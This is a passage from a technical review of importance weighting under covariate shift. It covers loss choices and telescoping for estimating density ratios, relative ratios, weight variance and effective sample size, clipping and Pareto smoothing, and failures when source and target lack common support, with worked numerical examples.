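E_S[φ(w(x)) − φ(v(x)) − φ′(v(x)) · (w(x) − v(x))],

where φ is a convex function and φ′ its derivative. The expression inside the brackets is the gap between φ and its tangent line at v(x), so it is zero only when v(x) equals w(x). For small errors it is about ½φ″(w(x)) · (w(x) − v(x))². The second derivative φ″ therefore determines how much an error of a given size counts at each value of the ratio.

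| Method | φ(t) | φ″(t) | At a ratio of 0.25 | At a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF and uLSIF | (t − 1)²/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | 1/t | 4 | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | 1/(t(1 + t)) | 3.2 | 0.05 |

Logistic regression penalizes an error of 0.1 in the weight 64 times as much for a young person as for an old one, while least squares penalizes it equally for both. Large weights have the most influence on the corrected model, so Zellinger designed losses for which φ″ increases with the ratio.

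Zellinger compared these losses with four standard ones, including least squares and logistic regression, on 484 real tasks from three datasets of texts, images and body-sensor signals. The experiments involved 9,174 networks and used the weights to choose settings for 11 methods of adapting neural networks to a new domain. The new losses led to higher average accuracy on two of the three datasets when the weights were used to score candidate networks, and on all three when they were used to combine networks. This is evidence that the choice of loss matters in practice. But the weights were only used to select or combine already trained networks, and the best loss for that purpose may not be the best for weighted training.

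### When source and target are far apart

If the source and target distributions hardly overlap, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate the density ratio poorly. Suppose one classifier gives the inputs in some region a 99.99% probability of coming from the target, and another gives them 99.9999%. Their log losses on a target example there differ by only about 0.0001, but the resulting weights are about 10,000 and 1,000,000. If the first classifier is right, only about one input in 10,000 in that region comes from the source, so the developer would need tens of thousands of examples there to tell which classifier is better.

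Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, it appeared once the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeded about 20 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. This divergence is the average of log w(x) over the target, so 20 nats corresponds to a typical weight of e^20, or about 485 million. Moderate shifts in many inputs can produce a divergence this large. For example, shifting each of 100 independent normal inputs by 0.63 standard deviations gives a divergence of about 20 nats.

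Collecting more data helps little. Rhodes and colleagues tried to estimate the ratio between a very narrow normal distribution and a wide one, using a correct model with a single parameter. Even with 10,000 samples, the estimate was far from the truth, and each time the sample size was multiplied, the error fell by only a roughly constant amount. Changing the loss is also unlikely to help much. *Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2025) derives a lower bound on the error that applies to a broad class of smooth estimators, whichever f-divergence loss they use. For root mean squared error, among other measures, the bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the divergence.

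Telescoping replaces the one difficult ratio with a product of easier ones:

p_T(x)/p_S(x) = p_T(x)/p_1(x) · p_1(x)/p_2(x) · … · p_K(x)/p_S(x).

The intermediate distributions p_1, …, p_K are called waymarks. The method has three steps.

1. Pair target inputs with source inputs at random and blend each pair in gradually changing proportions. Each set of proportions gives one waymark dataset. For discrete inputs, take some variables from one member of the pair and the rest from the other.
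2. Train a classifier to separate each dataset from the next one in the chain. The classifiers can share most of a neural network.
3. Convert each classifier's output into a ratio and multiply the ratios.

In the example with 100 normal inputs, telescoping with ten equal steps reduces the divergence from 20 nats to 0.2 nats per step, because divergence grows with the square of the shift. A classifier can easily estimate the density ratio at each step. On the narrow and wide normal distributions, telescoping was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. It was also accurate at 80 nats for normal distributions with 320 variables.

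One weakness is that each classifier trains only on inputs from two neighbouring datasets, but all of them must be accurate at the same input for their product to be accurate. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this a problem in their experiments, but they consider it an open question. They also did not apply the method to covariate shift, where correction needs more than an accurate ratio. In the 20-nat example, the average squared weight over the source is e^40, so even exact weights would leave an effective sample size too small to be useful. Telescoping cannot fix this, because it does not add labelled examples where the target lies.

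Later methods vary the same idea. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) trains one classifier to distinguish several distributions at once instead of a chain of two-way classifiers. Other methods replace the chain with a continuous path and train a network to learn how log density changes along it. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, notes that each intermediate ratio in telescoping contributes its own error to the product.

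*Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) also lists methods that first pass both samples through the same invertible map. The map leaves the density ratio unchanged, just as converting heights from centimetres to inches rescales both densities by the same factor. It can make the ratio easier for a model to represent, but it cannot bring the two distributions closer in Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it leaves that unchanged too.

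### The relative density ratio

Another response is to estimate a quantity that cannot become so large. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, compare the target with a mixture of target and source:

r_α(x) = p_T(x) / [α · p_T(x) + (1 − α) · p_S(x)] = w(x) / [α · w(x) + 1 − α].

The mixing coefficient α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the relative density ratio equals the ordinary ratio. For any larger α, it never exceeds 1/α, because the denominator is at least α · p_T(x). With α = 0.5, a weight of 4 becomes 1.6 and a weight of 1,000 becomes just under 2.

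In the least-squares method, only H changes. Its entries become α times the target average of φ_ℓ(x) · φ_k(x) plus (1 − α) times the source average, and the solution is again (H + λI)⁻¹h. Yamada and colleagues call this relative uLSIF (RuLSIF). They used the estimated ratio to measure how far apart two distributions are, and proved that the main term in the measurement's error grows with the maximum of the ratio. The ordinary ratio's maximum can be infinite even when both distributions are normal. In their illustrations with 300 samples from each distribution, the estimates generally improved as α increased.

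However, when α is above zero, the weighted error is a biased estimate of the target error. In the two-group example with α = 0.5, the weights are 0.4 for young people and 1.6 for old people. After rescaling, each group gets half of the total weight, although old people make up 80% of the target. The first classifier's weighted error is then 20%, halfway between its source error of 14% and its target error of 26%. Cross-validation on the least-squares objective can choose the kernel width and the penalty but not α, because changing α changes what the method estimates. Kimura and Hino therefore list the extra tuning parameter as a drawback.

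If α is the share of target inputs in the pooled sample, the probability that the classifier estimates, P(z = 1 | x), equals α times the relative ratio r_α(x). This probability cannot exceed 1, which also shows that r_α(x) cannot exceed 1/α.

### From errors in the ratio to errors in the predictor

The effect of an error in the weights depends on the model. Suppose the label is always 0 for young people and 1 for old people, and the model must predict the same number for everyone. Under squared loss, the best prediction for the target is 0.8. With the mistaken weights from earlier, 0.5 and 3 instead of 0.25 and 4, the fitted prediction is 0.6, and the excess target risk is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Halving both errors gives weights of 0.375 and 3.5, a prediction of 0.7 and an excess risk of 0.01. The excess risk falls to a quarter because the target risk is flat near its minimum. A model that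 could predict separately for each group would get both right with either set of weights.

In *Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Density Ratio Estimation in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), Yu, Zhou and Liu study how error in the estimated density ratio affects the excess risk of any method that first estimates the ratio and then minimizes the weighted risk. If the true risk has a property they call derivative vanishing, a ratio error of order ε adds only a term of order ε⁴ to their bound on the excess risk. They also apply their analysis to KLIEP and to uLSIF with kernels. Their experiment uses KLIEP on a toy classification dataset, so it provides little evidence about how often real problems have this property.

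Liu and colleagues analyse the case in which the ratio has no upper limit. Their estimator has three steps.

1. Estimate the relative ratio r_α(x) with a kernel method, using N unlabelled inputs from each distribution.
2. Replace negative estimates with 0, and cap the rest at D/(αD + 1 − α), the relative ratio that corresponds to a weight of D.
3. Convert the result back to an ordinary weight with ŵ(x) = (1 − α) · r̂_α(x) / [1 − α · r̂_α(x)].

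The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors in relative ratios near 1/α. With α = 0.5, for example, ratios of 1.90 and 1.98 become weights of 19 and 99. Liu and colleagues let D grow with N so that the bias from the cap disappears as the data accumulate.

They first assume that the relative ratio belongs to the kernel's function space, with smoothness ι ≥ 1/2 (a larger ι means a smoother function). The error in the relative ratio then falls as N^(−ι/(2ι+1)), the best possible rate under this assumption. They also assume that the source average of w(x)^q is finite for some q > 2. The exponent for the ordinary ratio is that of the relative ratio multiplied by 1 − 4/q, so the bound shrinks only if q is above 4. If the average is finite for every q, the rate can come arbitrarily close to that of the relative ratio. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) approaches the same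 problem differently. According to Liu and colleagues, it assumes that the ratio is smooth on every bounded region, with limits that may loosen as the region grows.

For the final predictor, Liu and colleagues assume that the true regression function also belongs to the kernel's function space, with a smoothness of r ≥ 1/2. With n labelled source examples, the predictor's error in the target can fall almost as fast as n^(−r/(2r+1)), which is nearly the best possible rate even for a developer who knows the true ratio. This requires all the averages of w(x)^q to be finite and N to be at least n^(1 + 1/(2ι)). Ignoring constants, a developer with 1,000 labelled examples would need a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution if ι = 1/2, and about 32,000 if ι = 1. Collecting that many may be realistic for web text but not for patients with a rare disease. The theory does not cover misspecified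 models, which usually benefit most from weighting.

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025), which appeared at a learning theory conference in 2026, makes no assumption about the regression function. But it only estimates the target average of one function with values between −1 and 1, such as the error of a model fixed in advance, and does not train a predictor.

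Suppose that weights above B/4 have a probability of at most ε in the target. Suppose also that the estimated ratio corresponds to two densities whose errors in total variation, a measure of how much two distributions differ, are at most ε for the target and ε/B for the source. If the developer ignores every source example with an estimated weight above B, on the order of B²/ε² labelled examples are enough for an error of order ε. For B = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is about 40,000, up to a constant. Even a developer who knew both densities exactly would need on the order of B/ε examples, or about 200, when weights above B have a probability of 2ε in the target.

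This partly restores the case for estimating the two densities separately. That method can work if the densities are from a family that is easy to learn, such as normal distributions, and if the source density is B times more accurate than the target density. Adil and Błasiok also prove that a classifier whose average log loss is close to the minimum always corresponds to a pair of densities close to the true ones, even though the developer never computes those densities. The number of examples needed depends on what the developer can assume.

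| Assumption | Method | Order of examples needed for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearby normal distributions with d independent inputs of variance 1 | Estimate both means | d/ε² |
| Both distributions in the same exponential family, a class that includes the normal | Logistic regression | 1/ε⁸ |
| log w(x) in a kernel's function space | Kernel logistic regression | 1/ε⁸ |

Halving the error takes four times as many examples at the first rate and 256 times as many at the other two. The slower rates are upper bounds and may overstate the number of examples needed. For the normal distributions in the first row, a sharper analysis shows that logistic regression also needs only about d/ε² examples. For kernel logistic regression, the bound also grows with the fourth power of the average squared weight, so doubling that average multiplies the bound by 16. The bound is therefore of little use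 for distributions as far apart as those in the 20-nat example, where the average squared weight is e^40.

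## The variance of extreme weights and ways to reduce it

Even if a developer knows every weight exactly, the average squared weight, E_S[w(x)²], determines how much a weighted average varies from one source sample to the next.

### The average squared weight and effective sample size

The variance of any quantity is its average square minus the square of its average. The weights average 1 over the source, so

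Var(w) = E_S[w²] − 1.

The effective sample size is (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i². In a large sample, Σ w_i is close to n and Σ w_i² is close to n · E_S[w²], which gives

effective sample size ≈ n / E_S[w²] = n / (1 + Var(w)).

The formula comes from the case where all the losses have the same mean and variance. A weighted average of n such losses is as precise as a plain average of that smaller number of them.

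In the two-group example, young people have a weight of 0.25 and old people a weight of 4, so

E_S[w²] = 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 0.05 + 3.2 = 3.25,

and 1,000 source examples count as about 308. The estimate of the classifier's target error, 26%, has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. A test on 1,000 labelled target examples would have a standard error of 1.4 points, and a test on 308 would have one of 2.5 points. The effective sample size is therefore only a rough guide here, because the two groups have different error rates.

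### Small shifts in many inputs

Suppose there is one input, with a standard deviation of 1 in both populations and a normal distribution in each. Its mean is 0 in the source and μ in the target. Dividing the densities gives

w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2).

For a standard normal x, the average of exp(tx) is exp(t²/2). Setting t = 2μ gives

E_S[w²] = exp(−μ²) · E_S[exp(2μx)] = exp(−μ²) · exp(2μ²) = exp(μ²).

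| Shift μ | E_S[w²] | Effective fraction of the sample | Effective size of 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 37% | 37,000 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.8% | 1,800 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 0.012% | 12 |

With several independent inputs, the weights multiply and so do their average squares, so E_S[w²] is the exponential of the sum of the squared shifts. A shift of 0.3 in each of 100 inputs gives exp(100 × 0.09) = exp(9), the same as a shift of 3 in a single input. Yet the effective fraction for each of the 100 inputs alone is 91%, so a developer who compares the two populations one input at a time would see little reason for concern.

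### Bounds on the error of weighted training

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, studied how far the weighted error can be from the target risk when the weights are exact and the loss lies between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds M, then for a model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|target risk − weighted error| ≤ M · √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

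This bound treats every example as if it might have the maximum weight. A second one uses the average squared weight:

target risk ≤ weighted error + 2M · log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 · E_S[w²] · log(1/δ) / n).

Here M is divided by n instead of √n, so a few very large weights loosen the bound less. For example, if a group makes up 0.03% of the source and 3% of the target, its members have a weight of 100, but E_S[w²] is only 3.9. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second bound allows an error of 7 percentage points, while the first allows 136, which is uninformative for a loss that cannot exceed 100%.

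Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose the weights are bounded, n is at least M²/Var(w), and the class of models includes one that is always wrong. Then, with at least some fixed probability, the weighted error of some model in the class is off by at least √(Var(w) / (4n)), which is 2.4 points in the two-group example with 1,000 source examples. Large weight variance therefore limits the accuracy of plain weighting, and a better proof could not remove that limit.

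Assuming bounded weights is restrictive. The blog post *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same variance and means 0.05 apart. They are almost indistinguishable, but the ratio of their densities is unbounded. The very large weights occur only where both distributions have almost no probability, and E_S[w²] is about 1.0025. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that requires only a finite E_S[w²]. It shrinks as n^(−3/8), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data, compared with 4 times at the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

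If the source and target have different standard deviations, σ_S and σ_T, even E_S[w²] can be infinite. It is the integral of p_T(x)²/p_S(x), which for normal distributions behaves like exp(−x²/σ_T² + x²/(2σ_S²)) far from the centre. The integral is finite only if the first term wins, which requires

σ_S > σ_T / √2 ≈ 0.71 · σ_T.

Cortes and colleagues simulated one case on each side of this threshold. Each point has two inputs. Points inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin are positive, and all others are negative. The source is an even mixture of two normal clusters centred on (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the target has clusters at (0, 0) and (0, 2). The candidate models are straight lines that touch the circle. With σ_S = 0.75σ_T, the error of weighted training fell fairly quickly as the sample grew. With σ_S = 0.3σ_T, it was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples and varied widely over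 the 40 runs. Testing only two ratios doesn't establish that the change happens at 0.71, and the narrower source also covers less of the target cluster at (0, 2).

More data helps little when the source is too narrow. Suppose both distributions have a mean of 0, with σ_S = 1 and σ_T = 10. Cortes and colleagues calculate that the most extreme of n source examples lies about √(2 log n) from the centre and has a weight of order n^0.99. This weight grows almost as fast as the sample, so a few extreme examples keep dominating the choice of model. With 1,000 examples, the most extreme lies about 3.7 from the centre, and 70% of the target lies further out.

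### How many examples are enough

The variance can also make the problem look worse than it is. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, considered the same weights in simulation, where researchers estimate an average under one distribution by drawing from another. They show that the number of draws required is roughly

exp(KL), where KL = E_T[log w(x)]

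is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. More precisely, let s be the typical fluctuation of log w(x) around its average in the target. A sample somewhat larger than exp(KL) by a few multiples of s in the exponent is enough, and one smaller by a similar margin is too small for some functions, including the constant 1. A similar result holds for normalized weights.

For the normal shift, KL is μ²/2, half the exponent in E_S[w²] = exp(μ²). At μ = 3, exp(KL) is exp(4.5), or about 90, while the average squared weight is 8,100. The two differ because inputs near 2μ = 6 contribute most to E_S[w²], and only about one source example in a billion lies beyond 6. Much of the variance therefore comes from samples that almost never occur. But s equals μ in this example, and changing the exponent by 3 changes the value by a factor of 20, so the result leaves a wide range around 90. It is more precise when KL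 is large compared with s.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition for the estimate to converge. The paper studies the probability of rare events, but applied to the whole target, the condition requires the sample size n to be large compared with the weight of nearly every target input. At μ = 3, the 21% of target inputs above 3.8 have weights above 1,000, and a source sample of 1,000 has only a 7% chance of containing any input in that range. The other 93% of samples include nothing from this fifth of the target, and their weights average about 0.8 instead of 1. The weighted error is still unbiased, but only because the rare samples that contain such an input greatly overestimate it. With 100,000 source examples, only 1% of target inputs have a weight greater than the sample size.

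A sample that misses the largest weights also gives a misleading estimate of the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that is fair in the source and lands heads 70% of the time in the target. The same weights apply to 100 independent yes/no inputs. By the formula, the required sample is about 3,700, give or take a factor of 50, whereas the average squared weight is about 2.8 million. In their simulation, the standard deviation estimated from the sample stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the actual error was large. They also prove that, however far apart the two distributions are, the estimated variance will probably fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance. The proof is mainly of conceptual interest, since for a tolerance of 0.1 that sample size is about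 10^303. They do not prove the same for normalized diagnostics, which include the effective sample size, but suspect that these may share the problem.

As an alternative, they propose the expected share of the total weight that belongs to the largest single weight. If this share is below, say, 1%, the sample is probably large enough. But they also give a counterexample. Suppose the source is uniform over a million values, and the target gives one of these values half its probability and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A source sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss that value. All the sample's weights will then be equal, so both the largest share and the effective sample size will look excellent, although the sample misses half of the target's probability.

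Under covariate shift, the developer also has target inputs, and half of them would be at the special value. Applying the importance-weighting identity to w itself gives E_S[w²] = E_T[w]. A developer with an estimated weight function can average it over the target inputs and compare the result with the average squared weight in the source sample. If the target average is much larger, the source sample is probably missing heavily weighted inputs.

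### Normalizing the weights

The simplest way to reduce the variance is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

normalized weighted error = Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i,

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. If a sample happens to contain too many heavily weighted examples, the numerator and the denominator both rise, and part of the error cancels. For a model that is always wrong, which is the case behind Cortes and colleagues' lower bound, the cancellation is complete and the estimate is exactly 100%.

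In a more extreme version of the two-group example, old people make up 1% of the source and 20% of the target, and the classifier again errs on 10% of the young and 30% of the old. The target error is 14%, and the weights are 0.81 for the young and 20 for the old. With 1,000 source examples, about ten of them old, normalizing reduces the standard error from 3.5 to 3.2 percentage points. It also introduces a bias because the denominator is random, but the bias shrinks as 1/n and is only about −0.06 points here.

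Normalizing only rescales the weights, so it does not change which model unpenalized training selects. It also cannot help when the source distribution barely covers the target. Cortes and colleagues describe a shift between normal distributions so large relative to the sample size that all the sampled weights are close to zero. The unnormalized estimates of the probabilities of any event and its complement are then both near zero. Normalizing makes the two estimates add up to 1, but the largest weight still exceeds the sum of all the others.

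### Clipping large weights

Clipping replaces each weight w(x) with min(w(x), D), where D is a threshold. This limits the influence of any single example, but inputs whose weights exceed D then count for less than they should. If the weights are not normalized, the bias is −E[max(w(x) − D, 0) · ℓ], where ℓ is the loss and the expectation is over the source distribution. For a non-negative loss, this bias can only lower the estimate.

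In the example with 1% old people in the source, clipping weights at 10 halves the weight of old people and lowers the expected estimate from 14% to 11%. The clipped weights average 0.9, so normalizing divides the estimate by 0.9 and raises it to 12.2%. This is still too low, because old people have 11% of the total weight instead of 20%. The figures below are approximate and in percentage points. The root mean squared error combines the bias with the standard error.

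| Weights | Bias | Standard error, n = 1,000 | Root mean squared error, n = 1,000 | Root mean squared error, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.8 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Exact, normalized | −0.1 or less | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Clipped at 10, normalized | −1.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Clipping is the best of the three with 1,000 examples, but exact weights are better with 10,000, because more data reduces the standard error and leaves the bias from clipping unchanged. A fixed threshold is therefore a poor rule, and one that grows with the sample avoids the problem. Edward Ionides proposed clipping at √n times the average weight. With 1,000 examples, that threshold would be about 32, so the weight of 20 for old people would not be clipped.

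Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that increasing the clipping threshold D with the sample size n can speed up learning. They study how quickly weighted kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of penalized least squares, approaches the best function in its class for the target. Without clipping, their bound shrinks more slowly when the weights are unbounded. In the least favourable case for a model with a fixed number of coefficients, it can fall as slowly as n^(−1/4). If D grows as a suitable small power of n, the rate can come arbitrarily close to the n^(−1/2) that holds without shift.

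The result also covers misspecified models, but it assumes exact weights, and the right threshold depends on quantities that a developer does not know. The result also requires the averages of powers of w(x) to grow no faster than factorials. This excludes the normal shift, where the target average of w(x)^k is exp(k(k + 1)μ²/2), which eventually outgrows any factorial.

Cortes and colleagues warn that clipping may remove the examples most useful for training a model. In their simulation with σ_S = 0.75σ_T, clipping had no effect until it changed the largest 1% of weights, and then it worsened performance. They expect clipping to help less when the large weights are correct than when those weights result from estimation errors. An isolated weight of 500 from an overconfident classifier is therefore a better candidate for clipping than the weight of 20 above, which comes from known group shares.

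Cortes and colleagues propose another way to trade bias for variance. Their method sorts the examples by weight, divides them into equal-sized groups, and gives every example its group's average weight. Using one group is equivalent to unweighted training, and using as many groups as examples is equivalent to full importance weighting. Averaging preserves each group's total weight, so heavily weighted examples keep their combined influence, but one or two of them no longer dominate their group. In a simulation on a single artificial task, they chose the number of groups by tenfold cross-validation, and the error fell faster than with the exact weights. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

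### Raising weights to a power

Flattening replaces w(x) with w(x)^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, every example counts equally, and at γ = 1, the weights are unchanged. Flattened weights no longer average 1, so a developer who wants to estimate an error rate needs to normalize them.

For the normal shift, w(x)^γ is proportional to exp(γμx), as is the exact weight for a target with mean γμ. Flattening therefore corrects for only part of the shift. The average squared weight after normalizing falls from exp(μ²) to exp(γ²μ²), so at μ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the effective fraction of the sample rises from 1.8% to 37%. But the weighted error then estimates the risk for a population halfway between source and target. The bias depends on how much the loss differs between that population and the real target.

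Raising the weights to the power 0.5 always gives them a finite variance, because the square of the flattened weight is w(x), which averages 1. This holds even when the original weights have infinite variance, as they do when σ_S = 0.3σ_T.

In the example with 1% old people, γ = 0.75 reduces their weight from 20 to 9.5 and gives almost the same result as clipping at 10, with a root mean squared error of 2.7 points for 1,000 examples. With γ = 0.5, the bias grows to −3.0 points and the root mean squared error to 3.3, slightly worse than with exact weights. With only two groups, clipping and flattening both simply set the weighted share of old people. The methods differ more when the weights vary continuously, because clipping preserves the proportions among all weights below the threshold, whereas flattening compresses the whole range.

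### Pareto smoothing

Clipping gives all the largest weights the same value. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) instead replaces them with values from a smooth curve fitted to the upper tail. The curve is a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, and its shape parameter k describes how heavy the tail is.

1. Take the largest M weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n. With 1,000 examples, M is about 95.
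2. Fit the generalized Pareto distribution to them, which gives an estimate k̂ of the shape.
3. Replace the M weights, in order of size, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution.
4. Reduce any new weight that exceeds the largest original weight to that value.
5. If k̂ is above 0.7, warn the user that the result is probably unreliable.

Each large weight now depends on about 95 examples instead of one, which reduces the variance. Some bias remains, but usually less than with clipping, because the largest weights remain spread out. In one of Vehtari and colleagues' illustrations, source and target are exponential distributions whose scales differ by a factor of three, and the weights have infinite variance. Estimates using the unmodified weights still jumped sharply after 100,000 draws, while clipped and smoothed estimates were much more stable.

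The diagnostic k̂ may be more useful than the smoothing. For a positive k, the expected value of w(x)^q is finite only for q below 1/k, so the variance of the weights is finite if k is below 1/2.

| Estimated shape k̂ | What Vehtari and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Plain, clipped and smoothed weights all work well |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Variance is finite, but the error of plain weighting grows considerably near 1/2 |
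| 1/2 to 0.7 | Smoothed weights still converge at a useful rate |
| Above 0.7 | Convergence is too slow to be practical, and error estimates are unreliable |

For two normal distributions with the same mean and σ_S below σ_T, k is 1 − σ_S²/σ_T². It is 0.44 at σ_S = 0.75σ_T and 0.91 at σ_S = 0.3σ_T, which is consistent with the simulation by Cortes and colleagues, where weighting succeeded in the first case and failed in the second. For the normal shift, the true k is 0 because every power of w(x) has a finite average, but at μ = 3 a sample of 1,000 does not reach far enough into the tail to show this. The fitted k̂ would typically be well above 0.7, which is an appropriate warning at that sample size.

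Common support makes the average weight exactly 1, so the true k cannot exceed 1. A k̂ above 1 therefore suggests that the sample is far too small or that some target inputs have no counterpart in the source. A low k̂ is weaker evidence because it describes only the weights in the sample. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's example with a million values, the sampled weights are all equal, so they show no sign of a heavy tail. When the weights are estimated, their errors also affect k̂, and a method that caps its estimates will keep k̂ from revealing a heavy tail.

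### Guarantees at high confidence

A developer who needs to be very sure of an estimate has an additional reason to modify the weights. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, study how to evaluate one decision rule from data collected under another, which uses the same weights. They show that for both plain and normalized weights, the error at confidence 1 − δ can be of order

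√(E_S[w²] / (δn)),

whereas the best possible order for any estimator is

√(E_S[w²] · log(1/δ) / n).

The difference is modest at 95% confidence but large beyond that. Going from 95% to 99.99% multiplies the first expression by 22 and the second by only 1.8. Both depend on E_S[w²] in the same way, so better weights can make extreme errors rarer but cannot remove the added error from a large shift.

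To reach the better rate, Metelli and colleagues take a power mean of w(x) and 1. The version they use in most of their experiments is

w(x) / (1 − λ + λ · w(x)), with λ between 0 and 1,

which has the same form as the relative density ratio and so never exceeds 1/λ. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bias is at most λ · E_S[w²] and the variance at most E_S[w²]/n. The best λ in their theory is √(2 · log(1/δ) / (n · E_S[w²])), which shrinks as the sample grows. In the example with 1% old people and 95% confidence, it is 0.036 for 1,000 examples and reduces their weight from 20 to about 12. With 100,000 examples, their weight would be 18.7. The formula requires E_S[w²], so Metelli and colleagues also give a procedure for choosing λ from the data.

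Clipping can reach the same rate with a suitable threshold. Metelli and colleagues prefer the power mean partly because it is smooth, which helps when the weights depend on the decision rule being trained. Under covariate shift, the weights do not depend on the model, so this advantage largely disappears.

In their simulation, the source distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the target distribution is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1.9, and the goal is to estimate the average of 100 · cos(2πx) under the target. With 1,000 examples, the average absolute errors over 60 runs were as follows.

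| Weights | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Plain | 5.84 |
| Normalized | 5.14 |
| Clipped | 4.22 |
| Power mean, λ from theory | 3.52 |
| Power mean, λ from the data | 2.06 |

This test favours strong corrections because the cosine completes many cycles over the range of both distributions. Its average is therefore almost exactly zero in both the source and the target, so shrinking the weights towards 1 introduces almost no bias. An unweighted average would have an expected error of about 1.8, lower than any figure in the table. Metelli and colleagues ran more informative experiments on 11 classification datasets, which they turned into decision problems with a finite number of actions. In these experiments, the power mean with λ from theory performed about as well as normalizing the weights.

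## When training and deployment inputs lack common support

A large but finite weight increases the variance of the estimate, which more source data can reduce. The weight is undefined where the source density is zero and the target density is not, and more data from the same source does not help there.

### A region without source data

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on daytime photographs and deploys it where 25% of photographs show night scenes. Daytime photographs have the same distribution in training and deployment, so each has a weight of 0.75/1 = 0.75. If the classifier errs on 8% of them, the weighted source error is 0.75 × 8% = 6%. The target error is 6% plus a quarter of the error rate at night, so it could be anything from 6% to 31%. Normalizing the weights gives 8%, which is the error on the daytime part of the target.

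In general, the weighted risk leaves out the uncovered part:

E_S[w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)] = target risk − ∫ p_T(x) · E[ℓ(f(x), y) | x] dx,

where the integral runs over the inputs with p_S(x) = 0. As Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, point out, the weighted risk is then strictly below the target risk for any loss that is always positive, such as the cross-entropy loss of most neural networks. The same gap affects training. Models that agree on daytime photographs have the same weighted risk whatever they predict at night, so their predictions there depend on the model class and the training algorithm.

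Fang and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a two-by-two grid. The source covers the two squares on the left, where the label is red at the top and blue at the bottom, and the target covers all four. The example has two versions with the same source data. In the first, the squares on the right have the same colours as their neighbours on the left, and a weighted classifier does very well. In the second, the colours on the right are reversed, and the classifier's accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

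An average weight below 1 over the source can show that the source doesn't cover part of the target. In the photograph example, the true weights average 0.75 because 25% of the target is uncovered. Weights from a well-calibrated classifier between source and target would have the same average. KLIEP and normalization both force the average to 1, which removes this evidence of missing coverage.

### Missing regions and missing samples

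An average below 1 can also mean that the source sample happens to lack inputs that the source distribution does contain. Suppose night scenes make up 0.05% of the source, which gives them a weight of 500. A sample of 1,000 photographs then has a 61% chance of containing no night scenes, which would make it indistinguishable from a sample of a source without any. In 20,000 photographs, the developer would expect ten night scenes if the source contains them at this rate, and none if it lacks them. A developer who knows how the data were collected may be able to tell sooner. For example, if the camera switches off at sunset, recording for longer will not help, and the night scenes have to come from elsewhere.

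When inputs are continuous or have many components, hardly any target input has an exact match in the source sample, even under common support. The developer then relies on nearby source inputs, which helps only if nearby inputs tend to have similar labels, and covariate shift does not imply that they do.

### Hardness results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions allow a learner to succeed with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Besides covariate shift, they considered two conditions on the class of candidate classifiers:

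- **Similar inputs.** Source and target give nearly the same probability to any set of inputs on which two candidates disagree.
- **A good joint classifier.** Some candidate has a low error in both the source and the target.

Earlier work had shown that these two conditions together are enough, even for unweighted training and without assuming covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the covariate shift assumption cannot replace either condition.

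One of their constructions uses closely spaced points between 0 and 1. The odd-numbered points are the source inputs, all labeled 0, and the even-numbered points are the target inputs. Each candidate classifier predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Every interval contains almost the same share of the source points as of the target points, so the two input distributions are similar in the sense above. But no point belongs to both distributions, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. The learner receives the same data whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1. Any classifier's target error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

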